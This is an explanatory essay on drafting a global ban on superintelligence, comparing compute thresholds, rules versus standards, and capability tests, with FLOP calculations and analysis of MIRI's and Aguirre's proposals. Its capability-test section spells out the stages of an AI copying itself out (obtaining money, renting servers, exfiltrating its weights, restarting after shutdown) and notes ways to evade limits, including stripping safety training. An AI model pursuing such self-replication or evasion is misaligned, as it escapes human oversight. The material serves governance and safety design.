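# Defining what a global AI ban forbids: compute thresholds, capability tests and definitions of superintelligence

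## What a ban's dividing line has to do

A global ban on superintelligence would be an agreement among states to keep anyone from building AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive work. Its supporters fear that people could permanently lose control of such a system. The agreement would need a dividing line, the part of the text that separates forbidden AI, or forbidden work on AI, from everything else. That line would have to rule out superintelligence while still allowing spam filters and translation software.

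Drafters have proposed three kinds of line. A compute threshold forbids training a model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. A capability test forbids a model that reaches a set score on tests of dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks. A definition of superintelligence forbids any AI that fits a written description. Some drafts combine them, using a written description to forbid superintelligence and measurable limits to forbid its precursors (the inputs, skills or research that bring it closer).

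### Naming something that does not exist yet

A ban on superintelligence has to draw its line at something that appears before the harm, while the system is still a plan, a training run or a weaker model. Most criminal law can wait for the harm. A court tries a driver for manslaughter after the death, and society survives a wrong verdict. With superintelligence, there may be no chance to hold a trial afterwards. If the ban forbade "AI that causes human extinction", no one could prove a breach in time to do anything about it.

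Drafters also have no existing superintelligence to examine. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, because physicists know roughly how much material a bomb needs. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for superintelligence, or whether there is one. Drafters therefore have to use a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on how laws for new technologies go wrong, explains the trouble with proxies using the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a park. "Vehicle" is a proxy for a purpose the rule doesn't state. The rule is over-inclusive if its purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, because it also keeps out vehicles that emit none. If the purpose is to stop loud music, the rule is under-inclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand.

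Lawmakers accept such misfits for practical reasons. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, observes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and communicate, and that companies can better predict how they will apply. It says this partly explains why regulators so often choose computing power, revenue or spending as the trigger, even where capability is the real concern.

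The risk grows when lawmakers write the proxy before the technology has developed. In 1992 the US Congress expected digital audio tape to become the standard way to copy music at home, and it passed the Audio Home Recording Act to collect royalties on the recorders. The Act described those recorders in detail, but people bought a different kind of device, and the Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out anything stored on a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the device fell outside the Act and acknowledged that the ruling would leave the law largely ineffective. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that the statute was obsolete in under six years.

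### How a model is made and how its computation is counted

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, which developers set in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, split into short words or pieces of longer ones, called tokens. It predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. In post-training, developers may fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, and does not change the parameters.

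The unit for all of this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Engineers estimate the total for pre-training from two quantities, the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D):

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

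Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites two thresholds that governments have used to impose duties on developers, well short of a ban: 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in a US executive order that has since been rescinded. This model is below both, but training it on 25 trillion tokens would take 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and cross the European threshold.

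The formula covers only pre-training, so a ban's drafters would have to decide how to treat the rest. Fine-tuning typically adds less than 1% of the pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to control AI through its chips. In the example, that means less than 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate from N and D, because the model also uses compute to generate the attempts that are then scored. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, here 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP. That is tiny compared with training, but a developer can let the model work through thousands of tokens before it answers, which often improves the answer. Brundage and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning and this extra computation at the time of use have both become more important relative to pre-training,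 the stage that early regulation settled on. Below, "training compute" means pre-training and post-training together unless the text of a proposal counts differently.

### Rules and standards

Drafters of a ban have to choose between what lawyers call a rule and a standard. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) illustrates the difference with driving. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, because only the car's speed determines whether the driver broke it. A law against driving "faster than is reasonable" is a standard, because someone also has to consider the weather, the road and the traffic. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, whereas a standard gets its content only afterwards. If a ban covers something irreversible, a ruling after the fact could come too late, so a standard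 would need some body able to give rulings in advance.

Each form produces its own errors. Korobkin imagines a town that forbids noise above 100 decibels after ten at night. Someone could then legally play music at 99 decibels beside an open window, a few inches from a neighbour trying to sleep. The limit may even encourage people to make noise just below it. Similarly, an AI developer who stops a training run just short of a FLOP limit complies with the rule while doing almost exactly what it forbids.

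Under a standard, people misjudge where the boundary lies, so some cross it without knowing and others stay further back than they need to. Korobkin expects standards to bring more violations than economists had assumed, and more litigation, because people read ambiguity in their own favour. In experiments, people who received the same description of a lawsuit thought the facts favoured whichever side they had been told to play. This is a reason to doubt that a vague ban would keep cautious companies well away from the boundary, as its supporters might hope. A company close to the frontier, and the government that hosts it, would have strong reasons to read "far exceeds human ability" narrowly for its own models and broadly for a rival's.

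Rules and standards also differ in when they require the most work. A rule takes a lot of work to write, because its drafters have to think through many cases in advance, but little to apply. A standard is quick to write but takes a lot of work to apply. Korobkin concludes that rules are worth the effort where the same dispute recurs often, and that standards are better where disputes are rare, vary widely in their facts, or concern a technology whose proper treatment changes from year to year.

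On those criteria, a ban on superintelligence looks like a case for a standard, because few organisations can afford the largest training runs and methods change quickly. But Korobkin adds that standards work best when the people bound by them and the people applying them share an understanding of the vague words. Rival governments may not share one, and they may have no common court to supply it. That gap seems to me too serious to ignore, and it is the main reason for drafters to look for numbers even though numbers suit the problem poorly.

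In practice, a rule can come to work like a standard, and a standard like a rule. A speed limit works like a standard if judges often excuse speeding, and a duty to provide "habitable" flats becomes more like a rule once courts have held that a flat without heating always fails. In a ban, a compute threshold starts out close to a pure rule, but it would become more like a standard if an agency granted frequent exemptions. A definition of superintelligence starts out as a standard and could become more precise through published decisions. Capability tests fall between the two, because the pass mark is a number but the score depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out the most a model can do.

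### Five questions for every line

Bommasani and colleagues single out three issues for thresholds in ordinary regulation: when a quantity can first be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can measure it as well. These issues are more acute for a worldwide ban, which also raises the problems of changing methods and of who controls the text. Together, they can be put as five questions.

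A ban's dividing line has to give the same answer to any two people who apply it honestly, because rivals find it hard to tell an honest disagreement over method from cheating. Even a speed limit can fail this test. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) recounts an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce the same simple limits. Run on identical driving data, their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations. A FLOP limit can also give different answers, for example when applied to a "sparse" model, which uses only some of its parameters on any given token. If such a model has 700 billion parameters, of which 70 billion are active at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the active count and ten times that by the full count. The active count is closer to the number of operations the chips perform, but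 a treaty would have to specify that it uses that count.

A ban's dividing line has to apply before the danger arises, and it has to cover the right systems. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but can test a model only once it exists and observe its effects on society only after release. Late results are acceptable for a rule that only requires paperwork, but under a ban on building they may mean that the forbidden system already exists, unless the drafters set the capability threshold low enough to stop its weaker predecessors.

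A ban can do harm by covering too little or too much. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so the treaty didn't cover it. The United States and the Soviet Union closed that gap only in 1979. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in America, covered too much. Its wording included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. People who expect superintelligence to be fatal will accept many needless prohibitions to avoid one gap like the one in the treaty. But they also have to keep the ban in force for decades, and prohibiting too much creates opposition to it.

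A ban's dividing line has to keep its meaning as methods change. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers caught up, and the government raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, after further increases, 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet controls of this type stayed in force until 2006. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* predicts that two simultaneous trends will weaken compute thresholds for AI. Cheaper chips will let more people reach the threshold, while algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed for a given result, will let more capable models stay below it.

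Tests face a different pressure, because the developers being tested can optimise for the score directly. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser and colleagues, 2026) describes whole development pipelines organised around performance on standard tests and safety audits. It argues that the usual remedy, a better test, treats each failure as an isolated technical fault, when the pressure to optimise will make the replacement less reliable too.

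A distrustful outsider should be able to check which side of the line a system falls on, because a government that suspects a rival of cheating will want evidence that does not come through the rival. Bommasani and colleagues warn, citing an earlier AI law in New York, that where companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, most may conclude that it does not. Outsiders can in principle repeat a capability test, but they may need to monitor the machines to confirm training compute, and they may be unable to observe the size of a training dataset at all.

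A single government can quickly reinterpret or move a dividing line. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the chipmaker Nvidia modified two of its products to fit under the limits and kept selling. A year later, the Commerce Department restricted the modified chips too, under a rule that took effect in less than a week. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said of any further redesign, "I'm going to control it the very next day". An agreement among many states has no such official unless its members create one, and they may hesitate to give anyone that power, since whoever can quickly tighten a limit may also be able to loosen it.

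*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), which examines what happens to compliance systems when power changes hands, draws on legal scholarship to argue that exact rules restrain officials who would let the meaning drift, but also help anyone who can foresee how compliance will be judged and plan around it. Drafters can soften this trade-off by stating the rule's purpose in the text, so that later interpreters can consult more than the number. The European AI Act also pairs its FLOP figure with other criteria and a scientific panel that can flag models below it. This makes the line harder to evade, but it also makes the line depend partly on the panel's judgment.

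## Forbidding training runs above a fixed amount of computation

The simplest way to write a ban on superintelligence is to forbid using more than a stated number of operations to train a model. People who propose this regard the number as an indirect measure of danger. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) He still wants a hard cap on computation. He argues that a worldwide prohibition needs limits that are as unambiguous as possible, and that huge amounts of computation are much easier to control than the abilities of software.

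### The case for counting operations

A compute limit can take effect before a dangerous system exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit a model's abilities, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. A developer can estimate training compute beforehand, so an authority can refuse permission for the run. The draft agreement comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. In a post explaining its figures, MIRI adds that people may be unable to contain a dangerous model once it exists.

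A compute limit also covers dangers that nobody has thought of, because it stops a very large model whatever its abilities would have been. Testers look for abilities they already fear, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) objects that such tests miss unknown ways for a model to fail.

Good evidence links compute to capability. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* describes scaling laws, found in many areas of AI, by which performance on the training task improves predictably as training compute increases. The compute used to train notable systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, and the largest advances in language, the game of Go and protein folding came from developers who used that growth. This supports the idea that capping compute would hold capability back, though only while methods stay roughly the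 same.

Finally, computation on this scale requires scarce hardware. Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, since both are expensive and hard to produce, whereas anyone can copy software across a border at almost no cost. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Aguirre concludes that a cap would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies and would not affect most computer owners.

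Arms control offers precedents for a numerical limit. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits on warships forced navies to scrap dozens of large vessels. The naval case shows that states will sometimes accept a limit below what they have already built. The comparison with kilotons is weaker, because a bomb's yield is a fairly direct measure of the harm it does, while a FLOP total doesn't measure what a model will do.

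### The four numbers in MIRI's agreement

MIRI's draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states that halts the advance of AI. No member could allow a training run above 10^24 FLOP, or a post-training run above 10^23. A run between 10^22 FLOP and the applicable limit would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The developer would have to hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute, and use only methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

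MIRI chose 10^24 FLOP because it is slightly below the compute used to train models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI did not consider models of that size dangerous, but set the limit lower to leave a margin for better training methods. That margin could be gone before the agreement enters into force, which MIRI expects to take one or two years. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with 10^24 FLOP after one year. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

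The post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP deals with models trained before the ban. The authors counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. The coalition could not stop people from running those models, so the draft tries to stop only large modifications, and it classes any further training of a pre-ban model as post-training. A powerful old model therefore stays legal while a weaker new one may be illegal, which makes sense if the purpose is to stop progress without taking away what people already use.

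The monitoring threshold of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far appeared harmless. It is also low enough for the coalition's technical staff to watch what mid-sized models can do. If small models started to perform unexpectedly well, the staff would know that methods had improved despite the research restrictions, and could lower the limits.

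The 16-chip limit balances the burden on ordinary owners against the risk of secret training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Two standard servers with eight chips each would be just within the limit, and three in the same building would exceed it. The definition also counts chips in different places if they work together over a network, so an owner couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. A lower limit would cover more hardware but be harder to enforce, and MIRI concedes that even a 16-chip cluster is probably too small to monitor reliably.

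The draft allows all four numbers to change. It also lets the coalition's technical body permit runs above 10^24 for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

MIRI acknowledges a weakness in its limits, which is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next token, but not what a given improvement in guessing means for abilities such as doing AI research unaided. They also assume fixed methods and data, both of which keep improving. MIRI therefore describes its limits as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough with the methods that exist when the ban begins, and that 10^22 is not enough even with methods that someone develops illegally afterwards. It compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake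 hard.

The analogy supports a low limit but doesn't establish how low it should be. One reader of MIRI's post thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about three days, and no treaty could police every such chip. The reader concluded that planners should try to avoid ever having to enforce such a limit. A compute ban is worth having only if dangerous training runs need more compute than the smallest run a government could hope to prevent, as MIRI's limits assume.

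### How long it takes to reach each limit

Chip time makes these totals easier to picture. An H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and training software typically gets useful work out of only part of that. At 40% of the maximum, the chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.26 × 10^22 in a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 79 chip-years, which a developer can spread over as many chips as it can connect:

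| Total FLOP | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | 50 years | 9½ months | 3 days |
| 10^27 | 5,000 years | 79 years | 9½ months |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, calculating that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume the chips use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and reach 50% of their maximum speed. Each chip therefore does about two and a half times as much computation per second as in the table. Scher and colleagues call these settings optimistic but realistic, and it is sensible to assume that someone evading the limit would be competent enough to achieve them.

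Either way, the figures support most of the design. A hobbyist with one H100 would need about four months of continuous training to reach 10^22 FLOP on the paper's assumptions, and more than nine months on those in the table, so nobody would reach that by mistake. A group hiding 16 chips would need between two and five years to reach 10^24. MIRI observes that even two years would be longer than any previous training run, and that someone might notice.

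The permitted cluster size fits the post-training limit much less well, and the proposal's reasoning about cluster size does not mention post-training. On the proposal's assumptions, 16 unmonitored chips would reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so a small group could download a pre-ban model that had already taken far more than 10^24 FLOP and break the limit in that time. Cutting the permitted cluster to eight chips, which the proposal says might become necessary, would only extend this to about five months. The post-training limit is therefore the easiest of the agreement's prohibitions to break in secret, and it covers the models that start out closest to being dangerous.

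### Why the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also proposed banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation from 10^21. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan by Miotti and co-authors, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It forbids training only above 10^27 FLOP, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce such agreements. Aguirre's proposed ban also starts at 10^27 FLOP.

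| Proposal | Forbidden above | Reporting, licensing or monitoring above | Limit on operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 (post-training 10^23) | 10^22 | none; clusters above 16 H100s monitored |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example | not stated | 10^20, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
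| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 as a prohibition. But Al Ramiah and colleagues, in a paper Koopmanschap also worked on, mention it only as a number that regulatory proposals often cite, and they do not argue for it over any other. The limits that drafters have actually proposed cluster at 10^24 and 10^27.

The proposed caps differ largely because they serve different purposes. Aguirre uses his as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. For weaker systems, he would require developers of AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous to have a licence, and would make them liable for any harm it did, even without negligence. He accepts that a compute cap would have to be quite low to prevent a disruptive AGI. *A Narrow Path* also has rules besides its cap. Aguirre describes it as a plan to channel all frontier development through one international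 body, with clear categorical prohibitions. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, because such a system could find ways to make powerful models with less compute. They therefore have to set their cap below the compute needed to build such a system, however much that is.

A training cap as high as 5 × 10^26 FLOP may allow someone to train a dangerous model legally, and governments would then have to control how people run it. Aguirre therefore also proposes limiting AI systems to 10^20 operations a second, very roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues try to avoid the need for such controls by stopping before any dangerous model exists. They argue that controls on running models would be more invasive than controls on training them.

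The proposals also differ in how they handle uncertainty about where the danger begins. When Aguirre published his in February 2025, no one had used as much as 10^27 FLOP to train a model, so his cap would have taken nothing away from any company and would have allowed models larger than any in existence. It assumed that the danger began above that level. A limit of 10^24 allows for the possibility that the danger could begin lower, but gives up the benefits of larger models that may be perfectly safe. No measurement can settle which limit is right while the danger point is unknown. If the fear is extinction, and the probability is anywhere near the 10% that Scher and colleagues use for illustration, the lower limit is easier to defend on safety grounds.

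A strong practical argument for the higher limit is that violations would be easier to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the speed used in the table of chip times, a hidden cluster of that size would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days but would need about eight years to reach 10^27. Inspectors might therefore miss a cluster that could break the lower limit, but breaking the higher one in a reasonable time would take a facility that is difficult to hide. MIRI acknowledges that larger runs are easier to notice but says it chose not to weigh this heavily. That choice seems to have a serious drawback, because a limit that rivals can't verify may not restrain them for long.

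### Compute thresholds already in law

The compute thresholds that governments have adopted so far only impose duties on developers. The European AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, required companies to report on models above 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10^26 to define a frontier model and includes fine-tuning in the total. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26.

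MIRI's limit is therefore a tenth of the European figure and a hundredth of the American ones, and MIRI would forbid training above its limit, while those laws only regulate training above theirs. A reader of MIRI's post warned that officials might reject the proposal because their own rules do not treat models of this size as frontier models. The reader also suspected that governments had based their thresholds on political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on the safety analysis.

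Some specialists doubt that even ordinary regulation should target individual models. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that an American law on frontier AI should cover large developers as companies, as financial regulation covers banks. Regulators would then not have to revise the threshold each time methods change. This approach suits a ban less well, because a ban must also cover government laboratories and small, unknown groups.

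The existing laws show that legislators can write a FLOP threshold and that developers can estimate where they fall relative to it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal study, traces scholarly support for such thresholds to 2023, when one early proposal was a national registry of large models. But these laws don't show how reliable the count would be when a great deal depends on it. A company just above 10^25 FLOP in Europe has to do more paperwork, whereas under a ban it would lose the model and so have a strong reason to dispute what belongs in the total.

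### What counts towards the total

Aguirre writes that people can audit compute with little ambiguity "once good rules for doing so are developed". The choice of rules can change the measured total by a factor of more than a hundred, for example when a model is trained on synthetic data, which is material generated by another model. Developers often use synthetic data for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one.

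Suppose a developer takes the model with 70 billion parameters described earlier, which took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and uses it to generate one trillion tokens of text. The developer then trains a new model with 7 billion parameters on that text. Training the small model takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text took 2 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The total for the small model is 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP if the rule counts only its own training, 1.8 × 10^23 if it also counts generating the text, and 6.5 × 10^24 if it also counts training the large model. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the small model is illegal only if the rule counts the large model's training.

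Scher and colleagues define a training run as computation that optimises a model's parameters. On a plain reading, this gives the lowest total because it leaves out the computation one model uses to write training text for another, which changes neither model's parameters. Developers could then transfer the abilities of large pre-ban models to small legal ones, unless the technical body kept distillation off its list of approved methods. Aguirre's detailed counting rules, in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, give the highest total. They include every computation that could have affected the model's output, back to the point where a human significantly changed the material.

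Read strictly, the broad rule would add a chatbot's entire training compute to the total for any model trained on an unedited web page the chatbot had written. This would rarely matter with a cap of 10^27, but so much online text now comes from AI that a cap of 10^24 could outlaw a large number of harmless small models. Drafters therefore have to choose the cap and the counting rule together, instead of leaving the rule to a technical annex.

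Merged models raise a similar problem. Developers can combine two models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. If each model took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train, both are legal under MIRI's limit. Aguirre's rule would count 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the merged model, while a rule that covers only training runs would not count the merge as a new run. If both models descend from the same base model, the drafters should also state that the base model's compute counts once, or the total will be too high.

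Repeated post-training could get around a limit that applies to each run separately. MIRI's articles forbid "any post-training run" above 10^23 FLOP and do not specify whether successive runs add up. A developer could train an old model ten times at 9 × 10^22 FLOP without breaking the rule as written. Inspectors would see those runs and could refuse them, but a series of runs just below 10^22 would need no approval. Aguirre avoids this by adding all fine-tuning to the model's original training total. MIRI couldn't adopt his rule unchanged, because many pre-ban models are already above 10^24, and even the smallest update to one of them would be illegal. One solution would be to give each pre-ban model a single allowance of 10^23 FLOP, shared by all models derived from it. The coalition would then need records of which models were derived from which.

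The proposals also differ on whether to count discarded trial runs. Before a large run, developers often train many trial versions with different settings and keep the best. MIRI's definition includes large-scale searches of this kind, while Aguirre's excludes trials that a human has discarded. If a developer trains 200 versions at 10^22 FLOP each and keeps one, the total is 2 × 10^24 FLOP under MIRI's definition and 10^22 FLOP under Aguirre's. Excluding the discarded trials seems hard to justify in a ban, because the search is part of what makes the surviving model good.

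Finally, the drafters must define an operation. Chips can work with numbers of 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits, and shorter numbers are faster to process but less precise. MIRI's draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number in 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Switching to 8-bit numbers therefore doesn't lower a developer's total, since each operation still counts in full. Miotti's 2023 treaty defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Read literally, it wouldn't count 16-bit or 8-bit training. If officials converted by length instead, its limit of 10^24 would allow 4 × 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers, four times as many as MIRI's limit of the same size.

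## Forbidding AI that passes tests for dangerous capabilities

A capability clause forbids any model that shows a specified dangerous ability in tests, however its developer trained it. A compute limit applies even to a model that has no such ability.

### Measuring the danger itself

A ban based on capability tests gets some cases right that a compute limit gets wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model described earlier learned from a much larger one, and its own training took only 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below MIRI's limit. If it learned the larger model's hacking skills, a test could reveal them. A weather-forecasting model trained with 10^26 FLOP would exceed MIRI's limit a hundredfold but could not attack anyone, so a ban based on capability tests would allow it.

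A ban on dangerous capabilities also doesn't need updating as training takes less compute. If the compute needed falls at the yearly rate MIRI cites, a dangerous model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take less than 10^24 before the end of the third year. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would then no longer cover the model, but a ban on the capability still would.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes a way to decide who may use which AI systems. It ranks three ways of estimating capability by accuracy and cost. Training compute is the cheapest and least accurate, general benchmarks are more accurate, and tests of dangerous capabilities are the most accurate and most expensive. The proposal would have regulators rely mainly on the dangerous-capability tests when deciding which systems need the tightest control.

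*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* proposes forbidding precursor abilities at exact thresholds, with strict liability, so that a developer would be liable without proof of intent or carelessness. It compares vague bans to tax law, where large companies follow the letter of the rules and still avoid perhaps 80% of what the law intended. The post warns that if specialists fail to define the dangerous abilities, policymakers will fall back on compute caps and companies will design systems to avoid them.

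One of the post's precedents is a limit on missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. It is a good precedent because range and payload describe what a weapon can do. But nobody can work out a model's abilities from its code and data the way engineers can work out a missile's range from its design, so a capability clause has to include a testing procedure.

The clause also has to say which models to test. A small dangerous model may be illegal, but nobody will notice it unless someone examines it, and Toh and Jain observe that public repositories hold millions of models. No authority could test them all thoroughly. Drafters would need an easy way to select candidates, and training compute is the obvious one. But selecting by compute would tend to miss small models, and the ability to catch those is one of the main attractions of a capability line.

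### Writing a clause on autonomous replication

A clause of this kind might read, "No party shall permit anyone to develop or keep a model that can copy itself to outside computers and keep the copy running without human help." It names an ability but leaves the testers to decide almost everything else.

The drafters first have to define "can". A model may be able to copy its own parameters with a single command if it has permission to read them, but may be unable to if it runs on a locked server. The clause could specify that the model starts on a typical company server, with an internet connection but no money and no password to its own parameters. It should also cover a model that is able to copy itself but refuses, because someone else could remove the refusal. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model that anyone can download, for less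 than $200 of computing.

The test next needs a set of tasks, which could cover five stages of replication: obtaining money, renting a server, getting the parameters out of the company's network, starting the copy, and restoring it after someone shuts the server down. Testers would run the stages separately and as a complete chain. They would use a simulated internet, because a success on the real one would be the replication that the clause is meant to prevent.

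The score depends heavily on elicitation (how testers draw out a model's capabilities), so the clause has to set a minimum effort. It could follow OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's testers use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, meaning software that gives a model tools and memory. If OpenAI plans to release the parameters, the testers also fine-tune the model. To stop developers from keeping a dangerous model legal by testing it badly, a treaty might add numbers, such as twenty specialists for six weeks and fine-tuning with 1% of the original training compute.

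The pass mark matters because a model that usually fails could still succeed if many copies of it try. Suppose a model completes each stage half the time, and success at one stage doesn't affect the others. It completes all five in 0.5^5, or about 3%, of attempts. If 100 copies of the model each made one attempt, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.969^100, or about 96%. The drafters might therefore forbid any model that completes the chain in at least 1% of attempts. To be 95% confident that a model's true rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 attempts with no successes.

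A safety margin would stop development earlier. A 1% success rate for the chain corresponds to about 40% at each stage, since 0.4^5 is about 0.01. The clause could require a developer to stop when the product of the five stage rates reaches 1 in 3,000, which corresponds to about 20% at each stage. Testers can measure the stage rates with far fewer trials than they would need to observe a 1-in-3,000 event. But if the same skill helps at every stage, successes would tend to occur together, and the true rate for the chain could be far above 1 in 3,000. So testers would have to run complete chains as well.

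The margin only helps if tests are frequent enough. If past models needed twice the training compute to go from 20% to 40% at each stage, the clause could require a test every time compute grows by 20%. That gives three tests before compute doubles, because 1.2^3 is about 1.7. Developers would also have to retest after post-training and whenever better scaffolds appear, because these can raise a model's abilities suddenly. For the same reason, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

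Finally, the clause has to set out what happens when a model reaches the limit. The developer might have to stop training at once, lock the parameters in a monitored facility, and not use them to train other models. A separate team could repeat the tests within two weeks, and the developer would have to delete the model if the new tests confirmed the result. The clause also needs a rule for inconclusive results. It makes sense to treat a model as forbidden until its developer shows it is below the limit, because a loss of control could be irreversible.

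### What the published lists would forbid

The best-known list comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, lists five "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do. They concern self-copying and self-improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about the other four. The statement makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross these lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says developers should demonstrate this to their national authorities.

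The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, 2025), launched at the United Nations in September 2025 and signed by more than 300 prominent figures, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. It does not endorse any particular red lines. Its organisers offer examples and expect scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions.

Companies have written more detailed thresholds for their own use. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Toh and Jain describe Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as similar in structure, with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and tighter release controls.

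| | Self-copying and self-improvement | Cyberattacks | Weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
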